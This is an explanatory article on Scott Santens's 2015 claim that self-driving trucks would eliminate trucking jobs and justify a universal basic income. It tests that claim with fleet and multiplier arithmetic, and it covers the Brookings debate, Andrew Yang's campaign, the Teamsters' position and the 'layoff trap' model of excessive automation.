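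The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects heavy-truck driving jobs to increase by 4% between 2024 and 2034, and delivery jobs by 8%. Its newest *Employment Projections* (2026) show employment in transportation and warehousing growing by 3.1% from 2025 to 2035, slightly less than in the economy as a whole. The agency assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and it warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. The projections are therefore weak evidence against Santens, who predicted much faster progress.

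### How many trucks it would take

A simple calculation connects the size of a driverless fleet to the number of drivers whose work it can do:

drivers replaced = trucks × yearly miles per truck ÷ yearly miles per driver

Suppose a long-haul driver covers 100,000 miles a year. A driverless truck needs no rest, but it still stops for fuel, inspections, repairs and trailer changes. If it moves for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, averaging 50 miles an hour, it covers 240,000 miles and does the highway work of 2.4 drivers. Suppose also that total freight stays the same, that every driverless mile replaces a human one, and that nobody has to ride along.

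On these assumptions, the 200 trucks Aurora wants by the end of 2026 could do the work of 480 drivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* projected about 241,200 openings a year, many of them to replace drivers who leave. Employers could add the 200 trucks without layoffs by leaving about one in 500 of those openings unfilled.

Replacing 100,000 drivers would take about 42,000 trucks. If bad weather or long waits for trailers limited each truck to 100,000 miles a year, it would take 100,000 trucks. Aurora's early trucks probably drove no more than that. If its fleet averaged five trucks over the first 14 months, each covered about 75,000 miles a year.

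A truck that lasts a million miles would need replacing after about four years if it ran 240,000 miles a year. A factory line that fits out 1,000 trucks a year, the rate Roush is aiming for, could therefore sustain a fleet of no more than about 4,000, enough to replace about 10,000 drivers. Sustaining a fleet of 42,000 would take about 10,000 new trucks a year. Americans buy more than 200,000 heavy trucks in a normal year, so manufacturers could supply 10,000 driverless ones if carriers wanted them and the equipment was ready.

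### The towns

Santens's argument about towns combines two kinds of spending. Drivers buy meals and motel rooms on the road, and they support families and pay rent at home, often hundreds of miles away. Driverless trucks would threaten spending in both places.

The effect at home depends on the local multiplier, which Santens did not estimate. Suppose people in a town spend a share *s* of their income on work done by their neighbours. A driver's pay then supports *s* of another job at the same wage, that person's spending supports *s*² of a job, and so on:

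local multiplier = s + s² + s³ + … = s ÷ (1 − s)

If people spend 30% of their income on their neighbours' work, 100 drivers support about 43 other jobs. At 50%, they support 100 other jobs. For 450,000 long-haul drivers to support 2 million other jobs, the share would have to be more than 80%. It could be lower if the other jobs, such as waitressing, paid less than driving, but it would still have to be very high.

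Such a share is unlikely because, as Santens himself notes, small towns are losing trade to Walmart and Amazon. Most of the money a trucker's family spends at Amazon leaves town at once, so losing that spending would eliminate few local jobs.

Rural towns could still suffer. About 40% of older truckers come from rural areas, but transfer hubs would be near cities. A driver who lost a long-haul job might have to move or commute to find local driving work. A county with many truckers could lose a lot of income even if it had no truck stop.

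Truck stops are the most exposed roadside businesses and employ about 70,000 people nationwide. Nearby restaurants and motels employ more, but many of their customers are motorists. Driverless trucks will still need fuel, tyres and repairs, and somebody will have to reach them when they break down, but truck stops will lose the meals and showers they sell to drivers. Operators could also refuel and inspect the trucks at transfer hubs, and a truck stop halfway between two cities would then lose fuel sales too. The hubs might create about as many jobs as the truck stops lost, but those jobs would be in other places, and a cook may not want to maintain sensors or know how to do it.

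Glenrio, the Route 66 ghost town Santens uses as an example, is an extreme case. Tucumcari, about 40 miles west on the same road, was also bypassed but still has around 5,000 residents. Wisconsin's transport department studied bypassed communities in the 1990s and found little harm to most local economies, though the smallest communities were at greater risk.

A bypass is also a harsher test for a town than driverless trucks would be, because it takes both cars and trucks off the old road, often within a day. Driverless trucks would remove only some of the truckers, over years, and people in cars would still stop to eat. Santens expected those people to sleep through the towns as well, but that depends on self-driving private cars.

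So few driverless trucks are running that nobody has yet been able to measure their effect on towns. The first effects might appear along Aurora's route between Fort Worth and El Paso, which is long enough that human drivers have to stop for meals and often overnight.

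## The case for basic income and how it was received

On 16 May 2015, two days after Santens published his essay, the technology forum Slashdot posted an anonymous reader's summary of the same argument, including the 3.5 million drivers, the 10 million people looking for work and the ghost towns. The post, *The Economic Consequences of Self-Driving Trucks*, drew 615 comments.

Many commenters doubted that trucks could run without people. One noted that airliners have autopilots and still carry two pilots, and others asked who would refuel the trucks, repair them and oversee the loading. Someone answered that one person could look after all the trucks within a couple of hours' drive, cutting a couple of million jobs to a couple of thousand. Another commenter thought self-driving trucks might at least remove one driver from the two-person teams that keep some long-haul trucks moving around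 the clock.

Commenters also disputed the essay's safety claims. One calculated that a driver's reaction time accounts for only about a tenth of a truck's stopping distance from 60 miles an hour, so faster reflexes would prevent few crashes. The calculation leaves out the drivers Santens had in mind, who are asleep or looking at a phone.

A friendlier response on the personal finance site The Billfold, *Why Self-Driving Trucks Are an Argument for Basic Income*, supported the policy but worried that people living on it would still be poor, and joked that there was time until 2020 to work out the details. According to BIEN, Ben Schiller cited Santens in a July article for the news site Co.Exist on how truck drivers might be among the first to lose their jobs to automation.

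### The Brookings debate

On 26 October 2015, Santens appeared at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with Nick Hanauer, a Seattle venture capitalist who had campaigned for a $15 minimum wage. The transcript, Brookings' *How Robotics Will Affect the Availability of Employment and Social Benefits* (2015), shows Santens making a stronger claim about trucks than he had in the essay. He had written that the incomes of roughly 10 million people depended at least partly on drivers. At Brookings, he spoke of 10 million drivers and workers in related jobs being out of work within a very short time, and asked how anyone could create that many new jobs in a few years.

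Hanauer replied that new kinds of work always appear and that nobody can name them in advance. He said government forecasters forty years earlier would not have predicted the country's 50,000 yoga studios. He expected some former truck drivers to make a living on YouTube. Santens objected that few people earn enough there and that building an audience takes time. Hanauer agreed that people would need help with the transition, and he hoped a state would try out a basic income. The two disagreed much more about whether jobs would run out than about what to do.

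A listener suggested that people had coped with earlier automation because it came slowly, and asked whether robots might now learn new jobs as easily as a phone installs an app. Santens thought so, and pointed to Tesla's new Autopilot software, which had gone out to all the cars at once. Driverless trucks have not spread that way, partly because they need extra hardware as well as software.

Another listener, Bob Finkelstein of the company Robotic Technology, proposed helping drivers buy self-driving trucks and run them as a business. Santens thought wider ownership would be an improvement, but doubted it could reach everyone who lost work. He preferred a basic income and said the country should aim for "full unemployment". Hanauer warned that automated transport would look nothing like the forecasts, so any preparations for it would be wasted. That is a good argument against a relief programme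 for one occupation, but a weaker one against a basic income, which pays people whichever industry shrinks.

### Who would buy what the machines make

The last step in Santens's argument depends on wages being both a cost to the company that pays them and income that people spend on what other companies sell. A driverless truck delivers the same freight as a driver would, but no one earns wages for driving it and spends them on food or rent. A single company that cuts its wage bill loses few sales as a result, because most of its customers work elsewhere. If most companies cut their wage bills and nothing replaces the lost income, they can produce more than ever but have fewer people to sell to.

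Santens's other possible outcome is that people who expect to lose their incomes stop the machines. In both cases society loses much of the benefit of automation, so even the machines' owners have a reason to share the proceeds. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, reports that the futurist Martin Ford makes a similar argument about artificial intelligence. Ford argues that consumers will need another source of purchasing power if jobs no longer provide it.

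The argument's weak point is that the saved wages do not disappear. Owners may spend or invest them, or competition may push down freight rates and leave shoppers with more money for other things. Demand falls only if the people who gain spend less than the drivers did, or if the drivers stay out of work for a long time. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that workers' and owners' shares of American income have stayed roughly stable through a century of labour-saving inventions, and that people could take the gains as shorter working weeks.

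Trucking is also far too small to cause a collapse in demand. At the 2025 median wage of $58,640, the roughly 450,000 long-haul drivers whom Gittleman and Monaco counted would earn about $26 billion a year, while American consumers spend about $20 trillion. Even if all 3.5 million drivers in Santens's essay earned the median and lost all their pay, the loss would equal only about 1% of that spending. His argument depends on automation eliminating work in many occupations at once, with trucking as an early example.

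### Helping drivers or paying everyone

Santens argues that displaced drivers will need help and that everyone will need a permanent income. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

In *Mexican Overdrive* (August 2015), the libertarian writer Todd Seavey disputed the idea that people replaced by machines would not find other work. He pointed out that about 90% of people once farmed, and that when machines took over most of that work, their descendants found other things to do. People had also wrongly predicted that player pianos would put musicians out of work. In a later interview with Wentz, *AI, Automation, and the Urgent Case for Universal Basic Income*, Santens answered that machines can now do mental and creative work too, which leaves people fewer kinds of work to move into.

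Seavey's history shows that economies recover, but the workers who lose their jobs may not. The move out of farming took generations, so many farmers could finish their careers while their children chose other work. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research showing that workers displaced in more recent layoffs suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

If only drivers need help, a basic income is an expensive way to provide it. The United States has more than 250 million adults, so paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost over $3 trillion a year before offsetting taxes or savings. Santens argues that the true cost is about a third of the full amount paid out, because many people would pay back their share in higher taxes. Even a third of $3 trillion is about 38 times long-haul drivers' total pay. The payment would also do too little for them, since $12,000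 a year is about a fifth of a typical driver's wage.

Severance pay, retraining and wage insurance would all cost less than a basic income. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has recommended wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, according to Hogg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). He would add long-term income support, possibly a basic income, if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale, according to a quotation in Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026). In 2015, Santens treated such a reduction as almost certain.

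Other writers would rely on existing institutions. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that governments already know how to deal with insecurity and that more productive technology makes the solutions easier to afford. His editor points out that most Americans have no job at any given time, because they are children, retired or caring for someone. The editor adds that programmes such as unemployment benefits and public health care exist to support people without wages. For trucking, Viscelli (2020), in *Will Robotic Trucks Be "Sweatshops on Wheels"?*, argues that policies on drivers' pay, roads and pollution will determine what kind of self-driving trucks companies use. Lawmakers could therefore influence the outcome before anyone loses a job.

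At Brookings, Santens also defended basic income on grounds that don't depend on forecasts about automation. He argued that someone with a guaranteed $1,000 a month could turn down a badly paid job, which would force employers to offer more, and that the money would recognise unpaid work such as raising children. He told Wentz that the United States should have adopted the policy decades ago, "if not centuries ago". He also said people should look for the damage from automation in inequality and stagnant wages as well as in unemployment.

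The delay in self-driving trucks does not refute the case for basic income, but it removes the essay's reason for urgency. Supporters then have to answer the usual objections about cost, inflation and people working less. Santens considers inflation the strongest objection. On work, he cites a trial backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which people who received cash worked about 2% less, which he calculates as 15 minutes a day.

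### Yang, the drivers and the Teamsters

The entrepreneur Andrew Yang, who promised every adult $1,000 a month, made truck drivers a leading example in his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. In Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), he said there were 3.5 million drivers, with an average age of 49, and imagined some of them rioting and blocking highways with their own trucks. By 2019 he put the number at 1.8 million, according to Business Insider's *Andrew Yang is promising to save truck drivers from their demise*. That is close to the number of heavy-truck drivers alone.

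Yang dismissed retraining, saying that government programmes made almost no difference to participants. To pay for the basic income, he proposed a 10% value-added tax, which companies pay on sales at each stage of production. He reasoned that a self-driving truck company would employ few people who pay income tax but could not avoid a tax on its sales. Yang put the cost of his plan at about $2 trillion a year, well below the $3 trillion or more needed to pay every adult. He said that the tax and existing welfare spending would cover about 65% of the $2 trillion.

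Yang also noted that drivers could not count on severance pay, since 87% of them had no union and many owed money on their trucks. Besides a basic income for everyone, his platform included a federal official to manage the transition to automated trucking and a plan to direct some of the savings to displaced drivers.

Truck drivers disagreed about both automation and basic income. Most of the dozens who spoke to Business Insider thought their jobs were too complicated to automate. A flatbed driver said she could not imagine a machine tying down and covering her loads. But one driver raised nearly $10,000 to put "Yang 2020" on his trailer, and others organised protests against self-driving trucks. Daniel McCreary, who hauled chicken feed, was growing uneasy about the technology, but he thought Yang's basic income plan favoured billionaires and wanted companies to pay higher wages instead.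 Yang dropped out of the presidential race in February 2020. Santens now advises Humanity Forward, the organisation Yang founded after the campaign.

The Teamsters union wants to keep truck-driving jobs and has campaigned for laws requiring a trained human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but the governor vetoed both. Such a law would protect drivers by removing most of the wage savings, a main reason for buying the trucks.

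At a Senate hearing on 9 June 2026, Cole Scandaglia of the Teamsters accepted that hundreds of thousands of people would not lose their jobs the following week. But he called it "ahistoric" to think that employers would choose not to eliminate most of their labour costs if they could, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks may take the wheel, but what about the jobs?* (2026). Chris Spear, president of American Trucking Associations, replied that autonomous trucks were one of many tools and would help meet growing demand "without replacing the truck driving profession".

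Spear's position is plausible while fleets are small and carriers can leave vacancies unfilled, but it does not answer Scandaglia's question about what employers will do once the technology works everywhere. The Teamsters' campaign resembles the resistance Santens predicted, though it works through legislatures and courts. The union is also asking for work, whereas Santens expected people to resist because they lacked an income.

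### The layoff trap

Hanauer had reversed the purchasing-power argument at Brookings, saying that robots could not take all the jobs because nobody would be left to buy what they made. Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University explain why companies might automate too much even if they all see the danger.

In their model, several identical companies sell to customers who include their own workers. A company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending reduces every company's sales:

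lost sales per job = wage × share of the wage not recovered × share spent on the industry's products

Suppose a worker earns $60,000 and a machine can do the job for $18,000, saving the company $42,000. In an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, the worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. With those shares, the industry loses $21,000 in sales, but if it has ten companies, the one that automates loses only $2,100 of that.

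Each additional job is harder to automate. A company acting alone keeps automating until converting one more job costs $39,900, which is what the company saves on that job minus its own lost sales. If the ten companies could decide together, they would stop at $21,000. Acting separately, they automate nearly twice as much as would be best for them, and both workers and owners end up worse off. With more competitors, each company bears a smaller share of the lost sales and has even less reason to stop.

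The result holds only if displaced workers recover less than their old pay. If they moved to better-paid jobs, the same reasoning would imply that companies automate too little. Trucking fits the model only loosely. Drivers spend most of their pay on things other than freight, so a carrier would bear even less of the damage from its own layoffs than the companies in the model do.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a basic income would not change these decisions. People receive it whether or not they have a job, so a layoff still costs the worker the full wage and saves the company just as much. Retraining and wage insurance help more because they replace some of the lost income. The full remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that other companies lose, or $18,900 in the example. They see a basic income as a useful addition that would raise living standards, and they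 caution that their result doesn't apply to every design.

Santens accepts that the trap exists but rejects the conclusion about basic income. In *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, he argues that the model shows no effect of the payment on behaviour because it assumes there can't be one. He thinks people with a secure income could afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a better job, and so would recover more of their lost pay. They might also buy more handmade goods and live music, which would create work for others.

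This is possible, but his main evidence does not test how laid-off people behave. He cites a study of Alaska's yearly dividend to residents, which found no effect on overall employment and an increase in part-time work. The study covers the whole population, so it does not show whether people who have lost a job recover more of their earnings. Some might use the money to work less and recover a smaller share.

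In the same reply, Santens objects to treating automation like pollution. He wants machines to spread as fast as they safely can, with taxes funding a dividend for everyone. By 15 September 2026 he had moved closer to the two researchers' position. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, Santens (2026) compares the spending lost through layoffs to pollution and supports a tax on automation. Companies could avoid the tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or a "Displacement Dividend" for the workers they replace.

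The Displacement Dividend resembles severance pay or wage insurance, the kind of help that the 2015 essay left out. It is not a basic income, because people who keep their jobs would not receive it. Santens still wants a basic income, and would fund it partly by requiring public companies to issue new shares each year to a national wealth fund that pays everyone a dividend.
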